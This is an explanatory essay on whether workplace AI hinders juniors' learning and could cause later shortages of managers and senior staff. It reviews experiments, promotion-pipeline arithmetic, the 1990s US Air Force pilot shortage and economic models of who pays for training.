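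The participants also received the same pay whether or not they solved the problems. A drop right after the AI is removed may therefore reflect annoyance or lost momentum more than lost skill, as *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out. Testing people after a longer delay is a better way to measure learning. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had used traditional methods.

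Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Fan reports on an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which those given access to AI later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a supervised test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, whereas people who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly links skill gains in a logic-puzzle experiment more closely to how much reasoning people did themselves than to how often they asked for help.

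*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the junior analyst's work, in which Wiles and colleagues gave some management consultants GPT-4 for data-science tasks. These consultants did the tasks better while they had it, but when they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. An analyst in the same position could hand in better reports for a year while her manager mistook them for a sign that she was learning quickly.

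Novices also often gain the most from AI in their daily work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant, and by up to 30% among the less experienced. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that these agents kept part of their gains when the system was down, so they had probably learned something from its suggestions. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports that people kept some of their improvement right after losing access to AI, with no sign of harm. But that experiment didn't test them on a new task of the same kind, and the follow-up came too soon to measure lasting skill.

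AI can teach people or substitute for their practice, depending largely on the type of help it gives. Most of the experiments involve students or short tasks, and none follows junior staff through the years it takes to become a senior analyst. Employers also usually reward finished work, which gives a busy junior a reason to ask AI for the answer.

### Finding polyps without AI

The best-known workplace study of AI and skill loss is about keeping a skill rather than learning one. A Polish team led by Budzyń published it in 2025. It examined colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four clinics introduced AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. They found at least one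 adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

The study covered 1,443 unassisted examinations by 19 doctors. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is not direct evidence of how trainees learn. The study was observational and compared different patients before and after the change. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether patients were selected at random for examination without AI. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference would be expected to raise the detection rate rather than lower it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no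 other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI.

A Norwegian trial gives some reason for doubt. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Seven of them had performed 1,000 or fewer colonoscopies when the study began. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

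| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically clear change was a rise in detection among less experienced doctors while they had AI. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group, so the less experienced doctors had neither learned from the software nor lost skill by using it. But three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by then, so an unchanged rate might hide slower learning, although detection didn't clearly rise with time in this study.

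Both results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work without the software again. If that is true, experienced employees who lean on AI too much may recover their skills quickly, but this would not help juniors who never acquired those skills.

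### Accounts from junior and senior engineers

Interviews give some idea of what changes at work, though they can't measure how much people learn. Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026. Six were software engineers with at least six years' experience. The eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers, so their accounts are mostly about university. They described getting good results without the mistakes they used to make along the way. One had earned the same grade in two similar courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he did the work without ChatGPT.

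People in both groups said, in almost the same words, that what was missing was knowing what not to do. A senior engineer said that code had become easy to produce but hard to check. If so, employers will need more of the judgment that people gain from making mistakes, even as AI removes many of the chances to make them.

However, a senior engineer at a large company said that juniors there still did and learned much the same things as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training may protect juniors at large firms, but they can't test this with 14 people recruited through their own contacts. Senior engineers may also overrate the value of their early struggles, since nobody interviewed people who struggled in the same way and gave up.

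Feng and colleagues studied working engineers, ten juniors with no more than a year's experience and ten seniors with at least five years. Five of the seniors helped design a realistic debugging task that required tacit knowledge. The juniors then had 30 minutes to find three faults in an unfamiliar program that showed no error messages, using an AI agent that could itself search and change the code. The other five seniors reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

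Five juniors fixed all three faults, four fixed one or two, and one fixed none. Half of the ten rated their understanding of the program at 2 out of 5 afterwards. Their average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 on the same scale. No group did the task without AI, so a hard task alone might have had the same effect. Still, some juniors fixed faults in a program they barely understood, and an employer that looked only at the finished code wouldn't have noticed.

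The seniors disagreed about what this means for juniors' careers. One complained that junior engineers now report a problem without offering a theory of its cause. Others thought AI could help juniors learn faster, because they can build, break and retry things more quickly. Another compared AI to earlier tools that spared programmers from writing low-level code. Programmers lost some skills as a result, but most no longer needed them. Similarly, an analyst may not need to learn to copy figures by hand, though she will still need to recognise a wrong total.

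### Learning to manage, and where managers come from

Part of a manager's job is technical. The head of reporting has to judge reports that other people produce, including with AI, and may struggle without ever having written one. But the senior engineers in Feng and colleagues' study also described work that has little to do with code, such as setting a team's direction and knowing which colleagues will support a project. One of them called coding "the easiest part". Entry-level work probably teaches these skills indirectly, as juniors watch their own managers and later help newer colleagues, but it gives them little practice at leading a team.

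People can also practise some of these skills with AI. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the measures, which is a large effect. Responding kindly in an exercise is much easier than telling a longtime colleague that they won't be promoted. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that AI weakens people skills as it can weaken technical ones.

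Employers can promote managers from their own staff or hire them from elsewhere. A manager promoted from within already knows details such as which office enters its claims late and whom to call about it. An outside hire has to learn these details but may have more experience of leading people. Outside hiring doesn't remove the need for junior work, since the new manager usually learned the trade at another employer. Yu and Moon report that South Korea's leading technology companies have largely stopped recruiting junior engineers in annual groups and now hire experienced people as needed, which leaves the early training to others.

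One start-up founder interviewed by Yu and Moon learned the trade as a part-time developer at a large firm, where he wrote code to order and spent his days debugging. In late 2025 he let many of his own junior engineers go, and he said this had not changed the company's output. Interviews like his can't show how far an employer depends on its own trainees, because neither Yu and Moon nor Feng and colleagues followed juniors into management or counted how many managers were promoted from within and how many were hired from outside.

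## How fewer junior hires can lead to too few managers

An employer that promotes its managers from within can estimate how a cut in junior hiring will affect their number. It needs to know the share of managers who leave each year (*q*), the share of junior hires who become managers (*p*) and the number of years this takes (*L*). Then:

Managers this year = (1 − *q*) × managers last year + *p* × juniors hired *L* years ago

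The part before the plus sign counts the managers who stayed, and the part after it counts new promotions. The number of managers holds steady when promotions equal departures, which happens when that number is *p* × yearly hires ÷ *q*.

### A hiring cut that shows up five years later

Suppose a company has 60 managers, and 10% of them leave each year. It hires 30 juniors a year, and 20% of each year's hires become managers after five years, so six new managers replace the six who leave. The company then buys an AI tool and hires only 20 juniors a year. The table compares a three-year cut with a permanent one.

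| Year | Managers after a three-year cut | Managers after a permanent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 58 | 58 |
| 7 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| 8 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 9 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 51.8 |
| 15 | 57.4 | 47 |
| Long run | 60 | 40 |

For five years, the company saves on salaries and has as many managers as before. The gap first appears in year 6. By then, a company that made the three-year cut has been hiring 30 juniors a year again for two years, but its number of managers keeps falling until year 8. The number then recovers slowly, because the gap shrinks by only a tenth each year. To get back to 60 managers by year 9, the company would have had to hire about 54 juniors in year 4, before the gap appeared. Juniors hired in year 6 would not become managers until year 11.

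A cut of a third is large for a typical firm, since most of the German managers Rost and Stephany surveyed expected no change. It is less extreme for software teams, since Raymond and Dillon found that junior hiring fell by roughly 40%.

### When the cut does no harm

If the company still needs 60 managers, both cuts cause a shortage. If AI reduces the need by 10%, to 54, the three-year cut does not cause one, because the number of managers never falls below 54.6. The permanent cut still causes a shortage, but in year 9 instead of year 6.

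The need for managers may also fall because there are fewer juniors to manage. A permanent cut of a third in junior hiring eventually reduces the number of managers by a third too, so each manager has as many juniors as before. A company whose managers only supervise junior staff would therefore have too many managers for some years and then the right number. The shortage Zywave warns of would occur only if managers also had other work that doesn't shrink with the junior team, such as running budgets, dealing with clients or checking what AI produces.

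Faster promotion helps only temporarily. Suppose the company makes the permanent cut, but everyone it hires from year 1 is ready to manage after three years instead of five. In years 4 and 5, it promotes two groups at once, and the number of managers rises to almost 68. The number then drops below 60 in year 9 and keeps falling toward 40, because *L* has no effect on the long-run number.

Promoting a larger share of juniors raises the number of managers an employer can sustain in the long run. If 30% of hires become managers instead of 20%, 20 hires a year are enough to sustain 60 managers. This may be fairly easy for employers that had more capable juniors than vacancies. A company that used to promote six of every 30 juniors, for example, may have had nine who could do the job. But if only those six could do it, promoting a larger share would produce worse managers.

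The company can also hire managers from outside. If it hires 20 juniors a year, it needs two outside managers a year to keep 60 managers. One company can do this cheaply and quickly, but if every employer in an industry cuts its junior intake by a third, they will all need outside managers that none of them has trained.

### The Air Force's missing captains and majors

The US Air Force went through something similar in the 1990s. After the Cold War, it had more pilots than it needed, and it cut its intake from about 1,500 new pilots in 1991 to fewer than 500 in 1995 rather than let any go, according to Air Force Magazine's *The Pilot Shortage Abruptly Ends* (2006). The resulting shortage took years to develop. An earlier article in the magazine forecast a shortage for 1998 at a time when the service still had slightly too many pilots.

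By 1999 the Air Force was more than 1,200 pilots short, about 8% of its requirement. *The Air Force Pilot Shortage* (Taylor, Moore and Roll, 2000) attributes the steep drop in pilot numbers mainly to departures. Nearly 70% of pilots were leaving at the end of their first service commitment, many for well-paid civilian jobs, and three pilots left for every two the Air Force trained. Small intakes of new pilots did more lasting damage to the mix of ranks. In 2006, the service had 13,652 pilots for 13,465 posts, but it lacked senior captains and junior majors for supervisory jobs because it had recruited too few pilots ten years before.

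The shortage also made itself worse, an effect the formula leaves out. An experienced pilot had to take part in virtually every training flight, so when experienced pilots were scarce, new ones flew less and took longer to become experienced. Juniors in a company could similarly learn more slowly if nobody had time to review their work, and *L* would then grow just as managers were becoming scarce.

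Planners had expected a shortage of about 2,000 pilots from 2002 to 2007, but it was gone by 2004 because the Air Force had doubled its intake and more pilots stayed after airlines stopped hiring following the attacks of September 2001. Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on *q*, which can change much faster than an employer can train anyone. The Air Force's current models allow for this. RAND's *Projecting Air Force Rated Officer Inventory Across the Total Force* describes one that tests different levels of retention as well as training. The comparison with companies is imperfect because an air force can't fill mid-level positions by hiring from competitors.

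### Why a firm may swing between too many seniors and too few

The formula takes the number of junior hires as given, but in practice a company bases that number partly on how much work its experienced staff can't get through. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model this decision in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*. In their model, each firm has a fixed number of tasks and employs just enough people to complete them. A senior completes more tasks than a junior. In each period, some seniors and juniors leave, and every junior with work to do has a fixed chance of learning enough to become a senior.

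The model is mainly about the firm's span, the number of juniors per senior. Friebel and colleagues call a firm a pyramid if its span is above 1 and a diamond if it is below 1. In the long run,

span = *q* ÷ [*a* × (1 − *d*)]

where *q* is again the share of seniors who leave, *a* is a junior's chance of learning the job, and *d* is the share of juniors who leave, all per period. Productivity does not appear in the formula. A firm needs a certain number of juniors to replace each departing senior, however much work any of them can do. If AI makes people more productive, the firm eventually has fewer seniors and fewer juniors in the same proportion.

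It can take a rough path to get there. One of the paper's simulations has 100 tasks, and AI raises a senior's output from 1.4 tasks per period to 2.42, while a junior's output barely changes. Half the juniors and 41% of the seniors leave each period. The model's equations then give these approximate numbers:

| Period | Seniors | Juniors | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 0.02 |
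| 2 | 24 | 40 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 | 1.10 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 | 1.04 |

When AI arrives, the 41 seniors can do 99 of the 100 tasks, so the firm needs only one junior. By the next period, 17 seniors have left and almost nobody has been learning to replace them. The firm has to take on 40 juniors to get the work done, which later gives it slightly too many seniors, and the swings continue but get smaller. Friebel and colleagues call the juniors who look for work during the hiring freeze a "lost cohort", while those who come after them find plenty of openings.

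The model's periods have no fixed length, but if 10% of seniors leave each year, 41% will have left after about five years. In that case, the freeze lasts about five years and the swings continue for a decade or more.

Whether a firm swings depends on how AI's benefits are divided between juniors and seniors. In this simulation, one extra senior today adds 0.59 of a senior next period, after departures. But that senior also displaces about 2.4 juniors, who together would have produced 0.94 of a senior. Having more seniors now leads to fewer later, so the firm overshoots. In another simulation, AI helps juniors much more than seniors. An extra senior displaces only about one junior, who would have produced 0.42 of a senior, and the firm moves smoothly to its new size. AI tools have often helped novices most, as in the study of customer-support agents, so smooth adjustment may be more common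 than overshooting.

A change in how fast juniors learn has a different effect, because *a* is part of the formula for the span. In a simulation where 45% of seniors and 40% of juniors leave each period, raising the chance of learning from 10% to 30% cuts the long-run span from 7.5 to 2.5, because the firm needs fewer juniors when more of them become seniors. Raising it to 95% cuts the span to 0.8, which makes the firm a permanent diamond. If juniors instead lean on AI and learn more slowly, as some of the experiments on skill suggest, the firm will need more juniors per senior than before.

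Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices learn by working alongside experts. In this model, better automation of entry-level work can slow growth even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because it can move novices from the most productive experts to less able ones.

### What the swing model assumes, and what job postings show

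The basic version of Friebel and colleagues' model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that seniors and juniors do the same tasks, so enough juniors can always replace a senior. It also assumes that juniors are in ample supply, hiring and firing cost nothing, and AI doesn't affect how many people leave. Seniors in the model are experienced workers with no particular role in leading others. Because the tasks always get done, a "shortage" of seniors only means that the firm is using more juniors than it will in the long run. The model therefore can't show what happens when a team has nobody fit to run it.

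Friebel and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. The long-run span stays the same if seniors and juniors do different work and need each other. If seniors have skills useful only at their own firm, the firm's value dips whenever it is short of them. Relaxing the assumption of a fixed number of tasks matters more. When AI makes work cheaper, new firms may enter the market, and if customers buy much more as a result, junior hiring booms before it freezes.

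Friebel and colleagues also studied US job postings from 2018 to 2025. They counted jobs requiring up to two years' experience as junior and jobs requiring six or more as senior. After 2022, more technology and finance firms advertised no junior jobs, or far fewer than the year before, and the ratio of junior to senior postings fell in both sectors. The researchers think this fits faster learning better than higher productivity, since only faster learning lowers the span permanently. But a productivity gain also lowers it for a time, and three years is too short to tell a temporary hiring freeze from a permanent change. They present these results as descriptive, and interest rates or remote work could also have affected the postings.

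### A model with a shortage in 2032

*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper last revised in October 2026, follows an imaginary firm from November 2022 to the middle of the century. Juniors at the firm do work that relies on codified knowledge, and seniors do work that needs tacit knowledge. In 2022, each kind of work makes up half of the total.

AI makes juniors 49% more productive and seniors 19% more productive, so the firm cuts junior jobs first. Junior headcount reaches its lowest point in 2027, 19% below its 2022 level. Meanwhile, as AI models improve, juniors can take over tasks that used to need a senior, so the firm needs fewer seniors too.

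The number of seniors falls even faster than the firm's need for them. In this model, juniors become seniors only by practising without AI on work that AI can't yet do well. By 2035, juniors hand more than half of their work to AI, and the firm produces new seniors at only 36% of the 2022 rate, while 5% of seniors retire each year. In 2032, the number of seniors drops below what the firm needs. For every ten seniors the firm had in 2022, in 2035 it needs 7.2 and has 6.8.

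Juniors' share of staff rises from 58% in 2022 to 66% in 2035, although their number falls slightly. So Catrinescu expects companies to have more juniors per senior, while Friebel and colleagues expect the ratio to return to its old level or fall. They disagree because Catrinescu assumes that AI hinders learning and moves senior work to juniors. In Friebel and colleagues' model, AI can only speed up learning, and there is no separate senior work to move.

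The date of the shortage depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The productivity gains come from experiments, but Catrinescu labels most of the other important values as assumptions. These assumptions include juniors' starting skill, the skill level that makes someone a senior, how fast AI companies turn tacit knowledge into something their models can use, and how much of a firm's work depends on knowledge found only at that firm. The table shows how much work the firm loses because it has too few seniors when some of these values change.

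| Assumption | Work lost in 2035 | Work lost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version (40% of work is specific to the firm) | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| 20% of work is specific to the firm | 0% | 4.2% |
| 60% of work is specific to the firm | 4.3% | 14.9% |
| AI learns a little from the firm's own seniors | 0% | 5.1% |
| AI companies absorb tacit knowledge twice as fast | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| AI is much more productive and easier to delegate to | 5.8% | 26% |

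Two plausible changes remove the loss in 2035, although it still appears later in every row. The low point in junior jobs falls in 2027 because of how fast Catrinescu assumes firms adopt AI, so that date isn't really a prediction either.

In the model, the firm employs 7% to 14% fewer seniors by mid-2026 than in 2022, depending on the version, but US payroll records show that employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has held steady or grown. Catrinescu suggests that real firms keep staff they don't strictly need and that demand for their products has grown, neither of which the model includes. It also leaves out changes in pay and hiring from other firms, both of which would probably soften a shortage. The model is useful for showing how a shortage could arise while AI is also reducing the need for seniors, but the year 2032 deserves little weight.

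### If AI learns to do senior work as well

The strongest objection to this argument is that AI may take over senior work before the missing juniors would have been ready for it. In the example of the company with 60 managers, a permanent one-third cut in junior hiring leaves it with 14% fewer managers in year 10. To prevent a shortage, AI would have to reduce the need for managers by only 14% over those ten years, as long as the need falls at least as quickly as the number of managers. Given how fast coding tools have improved, an employer could reasonably bet on that.

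Catrinescu's main reply is that stronger AI could make the shortage worse. In the version with the strongest AI, the firm needs 6.1 seniors in 2050 for every ten it had in 2022, but has only 2.3. By then, juniors delegate everything and no longer learn to do senior work. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about AI that takes over senior tasks faster. In the "stronger" version, AI makes people more productive and they rely on it more, but it takes over senior tasks no faster than in the main version. When Catrinescu doubles that rate, the loss in 2035 almost disappears. Even then, the model assumes there will always be some work that only an experienced person can do well, which anyone who expects AI to do that work too will reject.

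Another reply is that AI needs practising experts to keep its knowledge up to date as products, laws and customers change. Catrinescu points to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and a source of training data for early models. The site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. But the decline began before chatbots, and coding tools improved greatly while the number of questions fell. Catrinescu accepts that AI can generate its own practice where answers are easy to check. It is harder to see how it would do so for a decision such as whether to promote someone, where the result may be unclear for years.

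Companies may also want people to be responsible for what AI does. The blog post *junior engineers tragedy of the commons* predicts that firms will keep senior engineers to oversee coding agents, and reports that Amazon now requires senior engineers to review all AI-written code. That would sustain some demand for experienced staff, but firms might need far fewer of them if one engineer can supervise the output of many agents.

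Juniors might instead become a new kind of senior, good at directing AI and spotting its mistakes. Catrinescu answers that a junior has to find out that the AI was wrong, either from a senior, from the consequences or by doing the task without help. The paper leaves open whether people can learn enough by working with AI and dealing with the results. If they can, the number of seniors would fall much less than the model predicts.

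The objection is more convincing for technical experts than for managers. If an AI system can review code as well as a senior engineer, companies have much less reason to employ senior engineers. They may still want a person to lead a team and take the blame for its mistakes, whatever AI can do, but they would need fewer managers if they had fewer employees.

### No shortage so far

Nobody appears to have observed a shortage of managers caused by AI, so warnings of one are predictions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper that raises the same concern as Zywave, calls the mechanism only "structurally plausible". The business school IMD says companies that hire fewer juniors are running an experiment whose results may take years to appear. It also reports that IBM has warned of a shortage of experienced managers within a few years.

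Demand for experienced staff is the closest thing to a current sign of a shortage. Catrinescu cites Indeed job-site figures showing that US postings for senior jobs were 14.7% higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, while entry-level postings were 7.5% lower. But 30% of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with more than ten years' experience, which would be surprising if employers were struggling to find experienced workers. Some of those applicants may be in the wrong field or city for the senior vacancies.

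It is also too early for much of a shortage. If junior hires take five years to become managers and AI began to reduce hiring noticeably in 2024, the first gaps would appear in about 2029. Even then, it will be hard to tell how much of any shortage AI caused, because higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic boom also reduced junior hiring after 2022.

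## Why employers may cut junior roles despite the later cost

An employer that expects to run short of managers in a few years may still decide not to train any, because trained workers can take their skills to a competitor that spent nothing on teaching them, a point the economist Arthur Pigou made in 1912. Each employer therefore has a reason to train too few people and hire the rest from others.

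### Becker's argument that workers pay

Pigou's worry applies to general skills, which other employers value just as much. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) retraces Gary Becker's 1964 argument about the consequences. Suppose training makes an employee's work worth $20,000 more a year, but her pay stays the same. A competitor can offer her $5,000 more and still make $15,000 a year from hiring her, and another can offer $10,000 more. With enough competitors, and if changing jobs costs her nothing, her pay rises by the full $20,000. The employer that trained her never gets its money back, so employers won't pay for general training.

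In Becker's theory, the employee receives the whole gain from the training, so she has good reason to pay for it herself, usually by accepting low pay while she learns. Securities brokers with MBAs, for example, have worked for close to the minimum wage until they got their professional certification. Under this theory, people get too little training only if they can't afford it and can't borrow, and the remedy may be better loans rather than subsidies.

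AI makes it harder for juniors to pay in this way. Suppose a trainee produces $50,000 of work a year and takes up $30,000 of her colleagues' time. Her employer breaks even if it pays her $20,000. If AI makes her work worth $15,000 less, the employer breaks even only by paying her $5,000, which minimum-wage laws would rule out for a full-time job.

### Why employers often pay anyway

Many employers do pay for general training. German firms that take on apprentices follow a set curriculum, and the apprentices sit an outside exam, so most of what they learn is useful to other firms in the same trade. In 1991, Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training estimated that the average apprentice cost a firm DM 29,573 a year and produced work worth DM 11,711, a net cost of almost DM 18,000.

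Acemoglu and Pischke also calculated the cost of apprentices using assumptions meant to make it as low as possible. They left out the cost of part-time trainers, whom the firm would have employed anyway, and doubled the value of the apprentices' work. Firms with fewer than ten employees then gained about DM 10,600 a year from each apprentice, but firms with more than 500 still lost about DM 7,600. US agencies that supply temporary office staff also paid for computer and typing courses, although trainees had no obligation to stay.

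Acemoglu and Pischke argue in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that employers can profit from training because it often raises pay by less than output. If training raises an employee's output by $20,000 a year but other employers would offer her only $12,000 more, her own employer can match that offer and keep the remaining $8,000. The employer gains only if training widens the gap between output and pay. An employer that makes $8,000 a year from every employee, trained or not, gains nothing by training them.

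One reason for such a gap is that changing jobs is costly. Unions and minimum wages can also narrow pay differences between trained and untrained staff. In *Why Do Firms Train?*, Acemoglu and Pischke add that an employer knows its own staff's abilities better than competitors do, so competitors bid cautiously for them. As a result, employers can have more power over pay and train a lot when few people quit, but have less power and train little when many do. Booth and Zoega show in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* that employers may pay for general training even without narrower pay differences, though narrower differences make them more willing.

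An accountant's AI skills are mostly general, because she can use the same tools to check invoices at almost any company. But a competitor may struggle to tell how good she is, since recruiters give candidates who claim AI skills nearly as much credit as those with certificates. Many workers also feel stuck in the weak job market of 2026. By this theory, both facts should make employers more willing to teach AI skills. Employers also risk little money. If a $1,000 course makes an employee worth $2,000 a year more than her pay, it pays for itself in six months.

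Training a junior takes years and costs far more, so losing her is a bigger setback. Good training may also make her easier to poach. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large US company, where young engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away.

### A break-even sum

Suppose an employer spends $30,000 on training a junior, after subtracting the value of the work she produces along the way. If she stays, she is worth $60,000 more than her pay over the next three years. If she leaves, the employer gets nothing. Training pays if

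chance of staying > net cost of training ÷ value of a trained worker who stays

In this example, the chance must be above 50%. If AI then cuts the value of her work during training by $15,000, the net cost rises to $45,000 and the required chance to 75%. The table shows two more cases.

| Case | Net cost | Value if she stays | Required chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30,000 | $60,000 | 50% |
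| AI cuts the value of her work in training | $45,000 | $60,000 | 75% |
| AI also makes her more valuable once trained | $45,000 | $90,000 | 50% |
| AI cuts the value of her work in training, and the employer raises her later pay by $10,000 a year to match a competitor | $45,000 | $30,000 | 150%, which is impossible |

The last row shows Becker's point. A competitor with no training costs can afford to pay a trained worker $10,000 more a year, and an employer that matches the offer loses money on the training even if she is certain to stay.

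The sum treats a dollar in three years as equal to a dollar today, and it ignores what a later shortage of managers would cost. It also assumes that she either leaves as soon as her training ends or stays for all three years, but people leave at different times. If she has a 25% chance of leaving each year and is worth $20,000 for each year she completes, the employer can expect to get back about $34,700. That covers the original $30,000, but not the $45,000. An employer with average staff turnover could therefore stop training juniors because of AI without making a financial mistake.

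### When juniors pay for training with their work

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, calls this the "AI-Becker problem" in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm could train a first-year lawyer at little cost because it billed clients $400 to $600 an hour for her contract reviews. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for her training itself, and competitors can still hire her afterwards.

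Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The junior has no money to pay for training and can't simply promise to pay later, so she works for less than she produces, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains. She can also quit at any time and take what she has learned, so the senior teaches her gradually to ensure she always has a reason to stay.

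AI changes this bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work almost for free, so a junior is useful only once she knows enough to outperform it. It can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives the senior more to teach. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects by dividing the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who can only just outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. Below *e*, training gets shorter and is no longer sure to be as profitable, and further advances in AI could make training collapse.

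Suppose AI alone can do legal work worth $100,000 a year, and a trained lawyer using AI can do work worth $300,000, a ratio of 3. A better model then raises the value of the AI's work to $150,000 and the lawyer's to $360,000. The lawyer is more productive, but the ratio has fallen to 2.4.

A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the senior keeps everything the junior produces during *T* years of training, and both of them discount future income at a rate of *r* a year. The junior stays only if finishing her training is worth at least as much to her as leaving now with what she knows. This limits how productive the senior can make her at the start to a share *e*^(−*rT*) of a trained person's output. Over the whole period, the senior's gain in today's money is

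*T* × *e*^(−*rT*) × a trained person's yearly output

Longer training gives the senior more years of cheap work, but from a less capable junior. The senior gains most when the training period *T* equals 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. The junior then starts at 1/*e*, or about 37%, of a trained person's output. If AI alone can do more than that, the senior has to teach the junior more at the start and has less left to teach later. The table assumes a discount rate of 20% and holds a trained person's output constant.

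| AI's output, as a share of a trained person's | Ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 2.72 or more | 5 years | 1.84 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 0.89 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 3 months | 0.24 |

The gain falls by only 6% when AI can do half as much as a trained person, but by about 50% when AI can do 80% as much. In this version, employers would have little reason to stop training until AI was quite close to expert level, and would then lose interest quickly.

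Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a real occupation. The simplified version also assumes that the senior gains only from work done during training. It leaves out a further reason to train, described by Acemoglu and Pischke, which is that a company can profit by keeping its trained staff and paying them less than they produce.

### Which expert a junior learns from

Ide's model, revised in June 2026, covers a whole economy in which juniors compete to learn from the best experts. People live for two periods, first as juniors and then as experts. Each junior works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. An expert needs more than one junior to produce anything, so the best experts pass their skill on to several people, and average skill rises with each generation.

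Novices accept lower pay to work for better experts, but their pay can't fall below zero. They also have no savings, and they can't borrow against future earnings because a lender can't check or repossess know-how. Novices who would pay for a place therefore can't, and the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide interprets a wage of zero loosely, to include very long hours for modest pay, and cites firms such as McKinsey, which accepts 0.6% of applicants.

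Machines then become able to do more of the novices' work. In Ide's numerical example, ten experts now need 12 novices instead of 17. Every novice still finds a job, because experts who previously weren't good enough to employ anyone now take some on. The top 83% of experts now employ novices, up from the top 59%. Some novices therefore learn from weaker experts and later pass on less skill themselves.

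According to the model's equations, output is 68% higher at first, because machines are more productive than novices and more experts are working. But growth per period falls from about 30% to about 10%, so three periods later output is slightly lower than it would have been without the change. The example's discount rate suits periods of about ten years, so the loss would take about 30 years to appear. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how growth can slow without any fall in junior employment, which means a count of entry-level jobs would not reveal the slowdown.

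The best experts have little reason to prevent this. When one of them replaces a novice with a machine, the novice loses future income. The expert ignores that loss because the novice could never have offered a share of that income to keep her place. If future income matters enough, society can end up worse off than if nobody had adopted the machines.

Growth can also speed up if automation saves experts enough supervision time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. In the example, each expert would have to run at least 42% more projects to teach as many people as before. That is unlikely if the machines are only slightly better than novices, or if supervising the remaining novices still takes up most of an expert's time. Technology that creates new tasks for novices also speeds up growth, and automating tasks that teach them nothing does no harm.

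Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the slowdown better, but acknowledges that there is no data yet on where displaced juniors go. There are only anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model's assumption that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly is also extreme, though Ide examines imperfect copying in an extension.

### Managers who leave before the cost arrives

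An employer may have good reason to train juniors even when the manager who decides does not. If the training in the break-even calculation takes a year and the manager expects to change jobs after two years, he can expect his results to include the $30,000 cost and at most $20,000 of the benefit, even when the junior is certain to stay.

Caosun and Aral (2026) study a similar conflict in *The Augmentation Trap*. In their model, a manager decides how much an existing employee uses AI, rather than whom to hire. More use raises output immediately but gives the employee less practice. In the long run, her skill settles at her full potential multiplied by the share of work she does without AI, so an analyst who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

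In one example, a manager who expects to stay about three years sets AI use at 26%, while an employee planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The employee's skill eventually falls to about 75% of its potential at the manager's level, compared with 86% at her own.

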